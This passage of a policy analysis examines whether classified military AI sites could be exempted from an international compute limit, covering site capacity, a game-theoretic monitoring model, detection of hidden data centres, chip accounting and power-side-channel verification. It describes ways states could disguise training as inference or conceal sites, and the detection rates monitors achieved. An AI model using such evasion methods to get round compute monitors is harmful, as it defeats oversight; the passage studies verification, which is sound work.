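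Supporters mostly accept this. War on the Rocks says the new dialogue and channel would neither restrain innovation nor change the balance of AI power. But such measures might build the habits and channels that a later limit would need. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before an emergency.

The Cold War gives this hope some support. The hotline of 1963 led to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two superpowers agreed to set up in 1987. The centres later carried many of the notices that binding nuclear treaties required, so negotiators did not have to create a new channel for each treaty. In 2013 the two governments extended the centres' role to cyber crises. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American election, Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in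 the vote. The message got through, but it is hard to tell whether it had any effect.

But the treaties also depended on leaders who wanted limits, and Trump has ruled limits out. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be about as much as the current relationship can support, according to VOA. The talks could also become an end in themselves, a risk that War on the Rocks acknowledges. A government that can point to a dialogue every few months may feel less pressure to accept binding commitments.

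Voluntary returns could complicate a later negotiation. If governments expected a future cap to depend on their reported use, they would have a reason to exaggerate it beforehand. If they expected inspectors to check the old figures, they might report too little. Either way, negotiators could not simply take the returns as a starting point.

It also matters who takes part in the AI talks. Treasury Secretary Bessent has led the American side, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies control classified inference. Aalok Mehta, an AI policy specialist, told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it. Finance officials could use a hotline to tell each other about a runaway commercial agent. But talks to prepare for a limit on military inference would have to include officers who know what runs on the secret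 networks and are allowed to discuss it.

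## How much an exemption could undo a limit

The three positions differ first on how much an exemption for military and intelligence systems would weaken the limit. The world has millions of H100-equivalents of AI chips, most of them in commercial data centres. A government could therefore argue that its secret sites are too small to undermine the limit. Outsiders cannot check this without a count of the chips at those sites, but they can calculate what a site of a given size could do.

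### What 10,000 chips could do

Suppose that a treaty exempts one classified site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about four times the size of Venado. At 2025 prices the chips would cost a little over $300 million, which a large defence ministry could afford. The calculation rests on these assumptions, none of which is a measurement of a real classified system:

- All 10,000 chips run the same model.
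- Each chip can perform at most 990 trillion operations a second.
- The chips average 10% of that speed, because a chip that generates text spends much of its time waiting for data from its memory.
- The model has 100 billion active parameters (the ones it uses for any given token) and needs two operations per parameter for each token.
- Each AI agent handles 50 tokens a second without a break.

At 10% of its peak, a chip performs 9.9 × 10^13 operations a second. Each token takes 2 × 10^11 operations, so the chip handles about 500 tokens a second and the whole site about 5 million, enough to run about 100,000 agents at once. The site could process the roughly 100 billion tokens estimated earlier for GenAI.mil's first five months in under six hours.

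In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the figure at "over 30,000". The imaginary site could run about three times as many. On the same assumptions, 30,000 agents would need about 3,000 chips, slightly more than Venado has.

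The comparison is loose because an agent that counts as working may be waiting for a program to finish, and because Anthropic does not publish the size of its models. The result also depends heavily on the model and on utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips reach). The table shows how many agents the 10,000 chips could run at 50 tokens a second each.

| Utilisation | 10 billion active parameters | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
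|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 30% | 3 million | 300,000 | 30,000 |

The largest figure is 600 times the smallest. Larger models are usually more capable, so 10,000 agents running a very large model could be worth more than a million running a small one.

Reading could lower all of these numbers. An agent working through a set of files may read far more than it writes, and a token takes about as much computation to read for the first time as to write. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second and read nine new tokens for every one it wrote, the site could run 10,000 agents instead of 100,000. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because chips process tokens more efficiently when reading than when writing.

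An exempt site matters more under a stricter limit. A secret site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would add 1% to a country's inference capacity if a treaty left it a million for civilian use, but 50% if the treaty left it 20,000. The argument that classified systems are too small to matter is therefore most convincing when the limit is loose and restrains the country least.

### The same chips can train a model

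The site's operators could also switch the chips to training. Chips usually run closer to their peak speed in training than in inference, because they process large batches of existing text instead of generating text one token at a time. At 40% utilisation, the 10,000 chips would perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would reach 10^24 operations, the level at which the MIRI draft bans new training runs, in just under three days, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about a month.

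An exemption for inference would in practice also exempt training, unless someone can check what the chips are doing. A treaty could allow exempt sites to run models but not train them, and could require slow cables between groups of chips. But inspectors would have to keep checking the cables, and the exemption is meant to keep inspectors out. Exempting only small, separate clusters would make large training runs harder, but those clusters could still run many AI agents.

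Even a reliable promise to do only inference would leave a gap, because part of modern training consists of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The chips that generate the attempts can be in a different building from those that adjust the weights. A secret site could also have a strong model write answers that a developer then used to train another model elsewhere, and the site's operators could truthfully report that they had trained nothing.

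### Which uses need a lot of inference

Searching documents needs few chips. If each of the 10,000 potential users of Microsoft's system for American intelligence agencies asked 100 questions a day, and each question involved 10,000 tokens of documents and answers, the total would be 10 billion tokens a day. On the assumptions above, about 230 chips could handle that if the work arrived evenly, though the busiest hours might require several times as many. More chips would add little, because the analysts could not read more answers.

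Translation is similar as long as people read the results, but it becomes a much larger job if an agency translates everything it intercepts. Translating a billion 100-token messages a day into text of the same length would take up nearly half of the 10,000-chip site. A model a tenth of the size might translate well enough, and would take up about 5%. Bulk translation raises serious questions about surveillance, but it is unlikely to upset a military balance the way a secret lead in AI might.

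Volume matters more in cyber operations. Hundreds of AI agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and on the assumptions above a thousand agents would need only about 100 chips. A very small exempt site might therefore be enough for one serious attack. A large one would let a government look for weaknesses in many more networks at once and retry failed attempts. The benefit presumably shrinks as the easy targets run out and defenders notice, but there is no public measurement of how quickly.

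AI research is the strongest reason to worry about the volume of exempt inference. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal work and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training computation had not caused this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered this figure very uncertain.

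If METR is right, a developer can get better models sooner by running a lot of inference. A government trying to escape a cap could move such research to an exempt site. But the evidence has weaknesses. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and, by METR's account, removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR also warned that its measure may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

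The overall speed-up also doesn't show what another 10,000 agents would add. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The company's models were improving only about twice as fast. We should expect some gap, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, which also need chips.

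Estimates differ widely on how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 post by an AI safety organisation, guesses that they would have to work about five times as fast. Anthropic's estimate implied a factor of about 40. If the true figure is lower, a secret site running many AI agents could achieve more.

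A single research project can be cheap. gentic.news reports that Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap in one AI safety project at a cost of about $18,000, while two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. A government could copy that project without a large exempt site, but it would need one to run hundreds of such projects at once, along with people who could choose the problems and judge the results.

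The people who direct the agents may be the tighter constraint for now. Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August but did not work fully autonomously in any area it measured. A classified programme with a few dozen cleared AI researchers might get much less out of 100,000 agents than a leading company would. This constraint would weaken if agents learned to direct more of the research themselves, and METR saw some signs that they soon would.

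### How computing power shortens the time to respond

A government might accept a rival's exempt site if it expected to discover any secret advance in time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much time a government would have. The model concerns a pause in developing more capable AI, not a cap on inference.

Two countries, a leader and a follower, agree to the pause when the leader's models can automate machine learning engineering. The follower is six months behind. If the leader kept to the pause and the follower secretly carried on, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

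During the pause, neither country improves its models, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it makes research twice as fast. A follower that waits a year before cheating therefore starts with the same models but can do research twice as fast. It catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12, or in 5.7 months if it waits two years. After two years, the leader still has the same visible advantage but less than half as much time to discover the follower's programme and restart its own.

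A shorter window requires stricter monitoring. Let *w* be the window in months and *m* the average rate at which monitors would discover a secret programme, in discoveries per month. The programme then escapes notice for the whole window with probability e^(−*mw*). In Gan's example, a country receives a payoff of 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and the race resumes. It complies if

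3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

which means that *mw* must be at least 0.383. Monitors would need only a 32% chance of discovering the programme in time. That is enough to make cheating a bad bet with these payoffs, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

With a 12-month window, *m* has to be at least 0.032. When the window shrinks to 5.7 months, *m* has to be about 0.067, so monitoring becomes twice as demanding.

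Monitoring also costs money. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27*m*, so neither country will pay for an *m* above about 0.056. At that rate, monitoring can deter cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months. In the main example, the window falls to this length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

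Two changes postpone that date. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. The example stops there because the planned 36-month pause would then end before a cheating follower could catch up. All three results are dates during the pause, not the amount of warning a country would get.

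Other changes make an agreement harder. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the date comes earlier, at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. They also never reach one at the original monitoring cost if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months.

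Gan does not model a military exemption, but one could weaken a limit by letting computing power grow and by making monitoring more expensive. In the model, the window shrinks because the follower's computing power grows, so a cap on all of the follower's chips would stop the shrinking. A cap on civilian chips alone would let the growth continue at exempt sites. If the 10,000-chip site doubled every six months, it would have 160,000 chips after two years and could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in under five hours. Monitors who could not enter exempt sites would also need more effort to make each discovery. If that doubled the cost of monitoring, no agreement would be possible in Gan's example.

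The model also suggests that a small programme could be dangerous. In the main example, the follower's own research is only as productive as if it had 1.7% of the leader's computing power, yet it catches up within 12 months by learning from the leader. But Gan took the 12-month figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the follower's research productivity to match it. The 1.7% therefore follows from that assumption and is not evidence about any real country.

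The dates deserve little weight for similar reasons. Gan calls the inputs illustrative and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on strategic control. With the much higher catastrophe risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the countries could cooperate only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The general pattern is more robust, since every variant that gives a country any time to respond at the start gives it less after two years.

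The model leaves out much of what makes military sites difficult to monitor. In the model, monitors never raise a false alarm and both countries accept every discovery as true, but evidence about a closed military site would often be ambiguous. Monitoring in the model also costs money but does not expose secrets, and the exposure of secrets was Coe and Vaynman's main concern.

The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, but in Gan's own simulation, a leader that waited all 36 months would still reach the highest capability level first after restarting. The model allows inference for customers to continue throughout the pause, so it cannot show how much inference an exempt site could safely do.

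### Facts that would settle the dispute

How much an exemption could undo a limit depends largely on the size and layout of classified computing. If a country's secret sites held 2,000 H100-equivalents in small, separate clusters, and analysts used them to search documents, an exemption with a ceiling would weaken the limit only slightly. If the sites held 100,000 H100-equivalents with fast links between them, they could do 10^26 operations of training in about a month, and an exemption could defeat most of the purpose of a limit. The rate of growth matters too, because an inventory that doubled every six months would outgrow an initial estimate within a year or so.

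Measuring how much faster AI research goes when a developer runs more agents would be harder. A controlled experiment would compare the same researchers with and without AI, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that such experiments are hard to organise. To inform an inference limit, the experiment would also have to vary the number of agents. If the speedup levelled off after a few thousand agents, a cap on a large exempt site would achieve little unless it was very low, but if the speedup kept growing with each added agent, every exempt chip would make research faster.

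For now, the public depends on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast automated AI research, and calls for companies to disclose more. Such disclosure would help show what agents can do, but not whether a government was using its own agents for AI research, cyber operations or translation.

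Finally, how much an exemption could undo a limit depends on how quickly outsiders would notice that a site had changed its work. Monitors who took a month might still catch a long research programme, but a training run of 10^24 operations on 10,000 chips would have ended almost four weeks before they noticed.

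## Whether outsiders could find or count undeclared military chips

Outsiders must know that a secret site exists before they can notice a change in its work. Special inspections also depend on this knowledge, because inspectors can visit only sites that a state declares or somebody else finds. A ceiling on exempt chips would depend on it too. If outsiders could neither find nor count military chips, there would be a stronger case for settling for confidence-building measures.

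Outsiders can search for the buildings that hold undeclared chips, or follow the chips from the factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines both approaches for a treaty that controls AI hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as a treaty covers smaller clusters, because monitors would be looking for chips they do not know exist. The two researchers, both from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, worked from public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

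### What an air gap removes

An air gap mainly affects signals intelligence, the interception of communications. A commercial AI service exchanges prompts and replies with outside customers, while a classified one keeps that traffic on its own network. Training gives outsiders little to intercept even without an air gap because, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain, its distinctive traffic passes between machines inside the site. Downloads of data and software might give a faint signal, but an air gap removes it.

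Cutting chips off from outside networks also rules out one way of locating them remotely. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would answer messages from servers around the world, with the delay in the replies showing roughly where each chip was. A chip with no outside connection could not answer.

Signals intelligence could still target the officials who order equipment, the contractors who arrange deliveries and the engineers who make phone calls, since they often use ordinary networks. Spies can also sometimes get malware into an isolated network, as happened with Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges.

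An air gap does not hide a building, its power supply or its heat. Satellites can photograph the building and its power lines, and thermal cameras can detect the waste heat. Electricity records may show an unusually steady load, but a foreign government would usually need the utility's help to read them. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace. Seismic and acoustic sensors have to be close to the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Suppliers' sales records and what staff remember also remain as evidence despite an air gap.

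### How detection changes with size

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, uses a figure of 1,275 watts for each H100 chip in a server. At that rate, 100,000 chips draw about 130 megawatts (MW), before cooling. Scher and colleagues compare the power use of a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city. The table compares their judgements on finding data centres with those of Koopmanschap and Barten.

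| H100-equivalents | Power at 1,275 watts each | Koopmanschap and Barten | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Difficult to conceal, but impossible to rule out with full confidence | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Mostly detectable unless a state hides the site | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Much harder, because the site resembles ordinary commercial buildings | Unclear |
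| 100 | 0.13 MW | No distinctive outward sign | Possibly quite difficult below this size |

The drop after 10,000 H100-equivalents comes mostly from cooling equipment. A site of that size can fit into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of towers stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as hospitals and supermarkets.

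Koopmanschap and Barten take their threshold largely from one experiment, in which a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer searched satellite images for data centres. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to give a reliable detection rate. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the experiment shows analysts can find sites above 10 MW, but not how small a site a determined agency could find.

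Venado would draw about 3 MW based on the H100's power figures, about as much as the largest site that Clymer's program missed. The MIRI draft would require states to declare even clusters more than a hundred times smaller than Venado.

Scher and colleagues may also be too optimistic about military sites. They expect domestic authorities to help find the smaller data centres by requiring owners to report their chips, checking sales records and interviewing technicians. With a secret military site, those authorities work for the government under suspicion, so outsiders would have to rely on their own intelligence. Scher and colleagues disagree most with Koopmanschap and Barten about sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, which Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably track. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000, though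 they call their own estimate of what concealment can achieve very uncertain.

Finding a suspicious building would not show what it contained, because Bitcoin mines, smelters and paper mills can also draw 10 MW around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. These figures probably leave out many company-owned and Chinese sites. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so inspectors could visit the most puzzling large sites but not thousands of small ones.

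Better chips will make undeclared chips harder to find, because they can make a site more dangerous without increasing the power use and heat that detection depends on. Epoch's figures imply that the computing equipment for 100,000 H100-equivalents draws about 147 MW if the chips are H100s, but only about 83 MW if they are Nvidia's newer B200s. If satellites could still reliably detect sites down to 10 MW, the capacity of the largest site below that level would grow from about 6,800 H100-equivalents to about 12,000.

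### Counting from the supply side

Scher and Thiergart think monitors should concentrate on tracking chips, which they expect to be more reliable than looking for secret data centres. Several data centres can work together as one, and only a few companies make the most important parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Scher and colleagues argue that even classified programmes will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

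The method is to estimate how many chips the factories have produced and subtract those that monitors can trace to an owner. The remainder is the most that could be in unknown hands.

Koopmanschap and Barten start with 20.2 million chips produced worldwide, of which Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China, without naming the owners, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

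Koopmanschap and Barten call these units "chips", but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. It also puts China's share at just over 5%, and 1.12 million is about 5.5% of that total. The number of physical chips is lower, because many newer chips count as more than one H100. Inspectors would have to record chip types as well as count chips.

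Epoch's other figures suggest that the traced chips belong to seven large American companies, whose purchases are among the easiest to estimate. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 14.3 million at the end of 2025, or 71% of the total. Adding 550,000 for xAI and about 850,000 for the cloud company CoreWeave brings the sum to 15.7 million.

### From 4.5 million to about a million

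Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave "on the order of a million", but they do not show a calculation. To reach a million, investigators would have to trace about 78% of the remainder, the same share that Epoch traced of the whole.

Outsiders should be able to trace some of the remaining chips. Tesla, for example, has disclosed that it has 120,000 H100-equivalents. Many of the others probably belong to smaller cloud companies, or to national AI projects in countries such as Canada, France and Britain. A government with legal access to Nvidia's sales records could probably identify many of these buyers quickly. But these chips are spread among many more owners than the first 15.7 million, so tracing the same share again would take more work.

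Smuggled chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The upper figure is larger than the supposed remainder, so a million is a plausible order of magnitude but not a safe upper limit.

The production figure is also uncertain, because Epoch infers much of it from companies' revenue and estimated prices. A 5% error would add or remove about a million H100-equivalents. Epoch's range for Google's own chips is 3.1 to 4.5 million, but it assigned all of them to Google, so an error there would change production and traced chips by the same amount and leave the difference between them unchanged. An error in Nvidia's total sales might change that difference, because Nvidia has many more customers.

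A treaty body would also have to subtract unsold stock and scrapped chips, and keep the figures current. Epoch AI's ownership data end in 2025. It has since found that new computing capacity doubles every nine months, and that the chip company Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If monitors keep tracing the same share of a growing total, the number of chips they cannot trace will grow too.

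### What the balance leaves out

The number of untraced chips sets an upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, but it is not evidence that one exists and cannot be used to locate one. Epoch had identified the owners of 78% of the world's capacity but located sites holding only 15%.

A ceiling of a million is also very high, at 100 times the size of the hypothetical site in the previous section, which could run about 100,000 AI agents. The balance could rule out a secret programme as large as Google's, but not the smaller kind that worries opponents of an exemption.

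Customs records can sometimes narrow the search to a country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling. Investigators can detect the trade by comparing the two sets of records, but the comparison doesn't show who bought the servers or where they are now.

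A larger problem for classified AI is that the balance lists chips by owner, not by user. When a laboratory or agency rents computing power, Epoch counts the chips as the cloud company's. Of the seven large owners, five (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX, which has bought xAI) have agreements with the Pentagon for classified networks. If one of them sets aside a cloud region for secret work, those chips still count among the 15.7 million traced chips. The remainder is therefore not an upper limit on American classified inference, which could run entirely on chips with known owners.

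Counting chips by user would leave a larger gap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* estimates how much computing power the leading AI developers use. It puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the power capacity OpenAI disclosed. But Epoch thinks the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, and a classified customer's use would fall in the rest. The cloud companies could close much of the gap if their governments let them report how many chips they have set aside for secret work.

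### When a country makes its own chips

Outsiders can estimate American purchases partly because Nvidia publishes its revenue and describes its main groups of customers. They know much less about Chinese chips. By April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least when measured by the chips' rated speed. Epoch groups all buyers of Huawei's AI chips together as Chinese customers, so its figures do not separate the army's share from that of commercial buyers.

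The main difficulty is knowing how much a known factory produces and where its chips go, rather than finding hidden factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could secretly build a plant for the most advanced AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. Epoch AI can partly check chip output against the supply of silicon wafers, packaging and memory, but this check becomes weaker if a country makes more of those inputs itself.

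The MIRI draft would put monitors inside chip factories and stop production wherever the monitors could not track the output. China would have to open its factories to them, which may be easier to accept than opening its military bases. This accounting would also become more useful with time, because monitors would know about every new chip, while the untraced older ones would wear out or become outdated within a few years. Until then, an army could keep using chips it bought before the monitoring began.

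### A single military total

A state could also declare only the total computing capacity of its military and intelligence systems, without saying where any of it was. Other states would check this total by estimating how much capacity had entered the country, then subtracting what inspectors had counted at civilian sites and what had left the country or been scrapped under supervision. The remainder should match the declared total.

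Suppose that 1 million H100-equivalents have entered a country. Inspectors count 900,000 at civilian sites and confirm that 40,000 have gone to scrap. That leaves 60,000. If the government declares 50,000 military chips, 10,000 are missing, enough for the imaginary exempt site.

Monitors could notice 10,000 H100-equivalents missing from a total of one million only if they knew that total to within about 1%. A 5% error would be 50,000, five times the number missing. Factory records with serial numbers might be accurate enough, but estimates from company revenue are not.

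Public figures for China are too imprecise for outsiders to count undeclared military chips. Adding the range for smuggled chips to Epoch's 1.12 million gives a total of between 1.4 and 2.7 million. Even if inspectors had counted every civilian chip in China, they could not use these figures to tell whether a declared military total of 50,000 was true or too low by several hundred thousand.

A single total would still have advantages over the MIRI draft's register, which lists each cluster's location. Rivals would not get a list of targets or learn which agency had the most computing power, though they could see from yearly totals how fast the military share was growing. A single total would also reveal large-scale relabelling, because if a government classified a civilian data centre, the civilian count would fall and the military total would have to rise. A ceiling on exempt chips could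 use the same test.

Governments would first have to agree on which chips to count. The military total would need to include rented chips in classified cloud regions, or those chips would appear in neither the military nor the civilian count. Small computers on ships and vehicles might need a separate estimate.

### What staff could reveal

The builders, cooling engineers, suppliers, operators and AI specialists that a secret data centre needs can reveal it even if it is too small for satellites to pick out. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this evidence to become scarcer too as sites shrink, because a smaller site needs fewer of these people. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as "very useful" for international monitoring at every site size down to 16 H100-equivalents. They rate interviews as only somewhat useful, because inspectors would probably conduct them as spot checks.

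These are judgements rather than measurements, and they assume an unusual political situation. Scher and colleagues expect their treaty to come about only if many people fear superintelligence. In that case, staff who saw a violation might speak out to protect everyone, including themselves. An engineer who learned that an intelligence agency was running more inference than a treaty allowed would have much less reason to risk prison by speaking out.

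Insiders who told foreign inspectors about undeclared military chips would risk prison. The American Espionage Act makes it a crime to pass defence secrets to a foreign government, and the laws that protect intelligence whistleblowers cover complaints to inspectors general and to Congress, not to foreign inspectors. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's secret nuclear site at Dimona, gave the Sunday Times photographs and a detailed description of the site, from which outside experts learned a great deal about Israel's nuclear weapons. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison.

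The MIRI draft tries to protect whistleblowers through secure reporting channels and asylum. Scher and colleagues point to a 1949 US law that lets the CIA bring up to 100 defectors and their families into the country each year, and to a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to Soviet weapons scientists. They also consider paying whistleblowers, but warn that governments may see this as bribing their citizens to defect. A treaty could instead require each state to change its secrecy law so that staff could report the existence and size of an undeclared cluster, but not what it is used for. That limit would be hard to keep to in an interview, and security officers would probably object to any exception.

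Another weakness of interviews is that a refusal to answer would tell an inspector very little. Officers with a duty of secrecy would refuse to answer many questions whether or not they were hiding a violation. Informants may also lie. An Iraqi known as Curveball told German intelligence about mobile germ laboratories that did not exist, and the United States used his story in its case for the 2003 war.

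Declaring only a single military total would make tips harder to use. If a state had declared the address of every cluster, inspectors could check whether the site an informant described was on the list. If it had declared only a total, neither the informant nor the inspectors would know whether the total included that site. A tip would show a breach only if it described more capacity than the state had declared altogether. A state that kept its addresses secret would therefore make its whistleblowers less useful as evidence of its honesty.

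### Trials that could settle the dispute

A government could get better evidence on detection before signing a treaty. It could give analysts satellite images and power data for a region that contains secret sites of known size, along with hospitals, factories and ordinary data centres, and ask which buildings they suspected. Repeating the test with sites of 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents would show how many sites the analysts missed and how often they wrongly suspected other buildings. The government would probably keep the results secret, but it would know whether it could rely on its own satellites.

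Allied governments could test the balance on their own chips. They would subtract the number of chips counted at civilian sites from the total in chip makers' sales records, then compare the remainder with the military total their own officials had compiled in secret. If the two figures agreed to within 1%, a declared total could support a ceiling on exempt chips of about the size discussed here. If they were 10% apart even with full access to the records, a rival with less access could not check the declared total.

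Chips made in China would remain the hardest to count. The United States would need either a trusted count from Huawei's suppliers and factories or an independent estimate precise enough to replace it. Beijing would face a similar problem with the classified regions of American cloud companies, because it could know who owned every chip there without knowing how many the Pentagon was using.

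## Whether a secret site could show what it runs

Even after inspectors had counted the chips at a classified site, the government might still have to prove something narrow about what the chips were doing, while hiding its models, prompts and users. Four claims could matter, in rising order of difficulty:

1. The chips are off.
2. They run models but do not train them.
3. They do no more than an agreed amount of inference.
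4. They do not serve a forbidden use, such as choosing targets without human approval.

Researchers have tested ways of checking parts of these claims, mostly on single chips in laboratories or in simulations.

### Showing that chips are off

Scher and Thiergart would verify a shutdown using the site's power draw and knowledge of its generators. Inspectors could also disconnect the racks and seal the switches. A building whose chips are off needs little power beyond lighting and alarms, so a meter would reveal even 100 running chips, which would add about 130 kilowatts. A single server with eight chips would add only about 10 kilowatts, which might be mistaken for heating, so inspectors would depend on the seals to rule out cheating on that scale.

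A promise that chips are merely idle would be harder to check. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that an idle Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing. Given that range and the meter's error, a chip could run a real model at about 5% of its peak speed while its power readings still looked idle. A treaty would therefore need to require governments to cut power to the chips.

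### Showing that chips are not training

Inspectors could divide a site into groups of 100 chips and allow each group only one slow cable to the rest of the network. This would hinder training because the groups must repeatedly combine their adjustments to the weights. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one set of adjustments takes up about 200 gigabytes.

Suppose the cable carries 10 megabits a second. If each chip produces 500 tokens a second, as assumed earlier, the group's output needs less than 1 megabit a second, and text prompts would rarely fill the rest. Sending one set of training adjustments would take about 44 hours, and a large training run needs many thousands of these exchanges. A group that trained a model without using the cable would need almost ten months to reach 10^24 operations.

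The main weakness of this method is that engineers keep finding ways to train with less communication, for example by exchanging adjustments less often. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training across distant data centres will lose little efficiency. In that case, slow cables would delay a training run much less. They also would not stop one group from adapting an existing model.

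**Electric current.** Training also leaves a physical trace, called a side channel, that outsiders can measure without reading any data. At the end of each training step, the chip updates the weights. This mostly involves moving numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, taking 10 million readings a second. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

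Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested the software on each disguise after giving it examples of only the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. The fourth disguise mixed small weight updates into long stretches of ordinary inference. The software caught 48–88% of that training, or at least 98% after they added a rule that looked for a dip in power. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

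In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson showed the software only permitted work, rather than examples of training, so that it would flag anything else. The test used one H200, a current probe that took about 200,000 readings a second, and 23.4 hours of recordings. The chip ran a very small language model, with 168 million parameters. Permitted work consisted of reading prompts, generating replies and sitting idle. Kimpson hid training in five ways, including alternating it with inference, running both at once on the same chip, and varying the timing of the training steps.

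The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows in which the chip was generating replies and 0.1% of idle ones. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when it flagged three windows out of five. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

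These results are impressive for one chip, but they would be hard to extend to a large site. The chip was generating replies for only about half an hour of those 8.8 hours, which is too short to rule out as many as six false alarms an hour during inference. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour at a site with 10,000 monitored chips. An alarm also shows only that the work differs from what the operator declared. For example, the monitor was in alarm almost all the time when Kimpson ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI.

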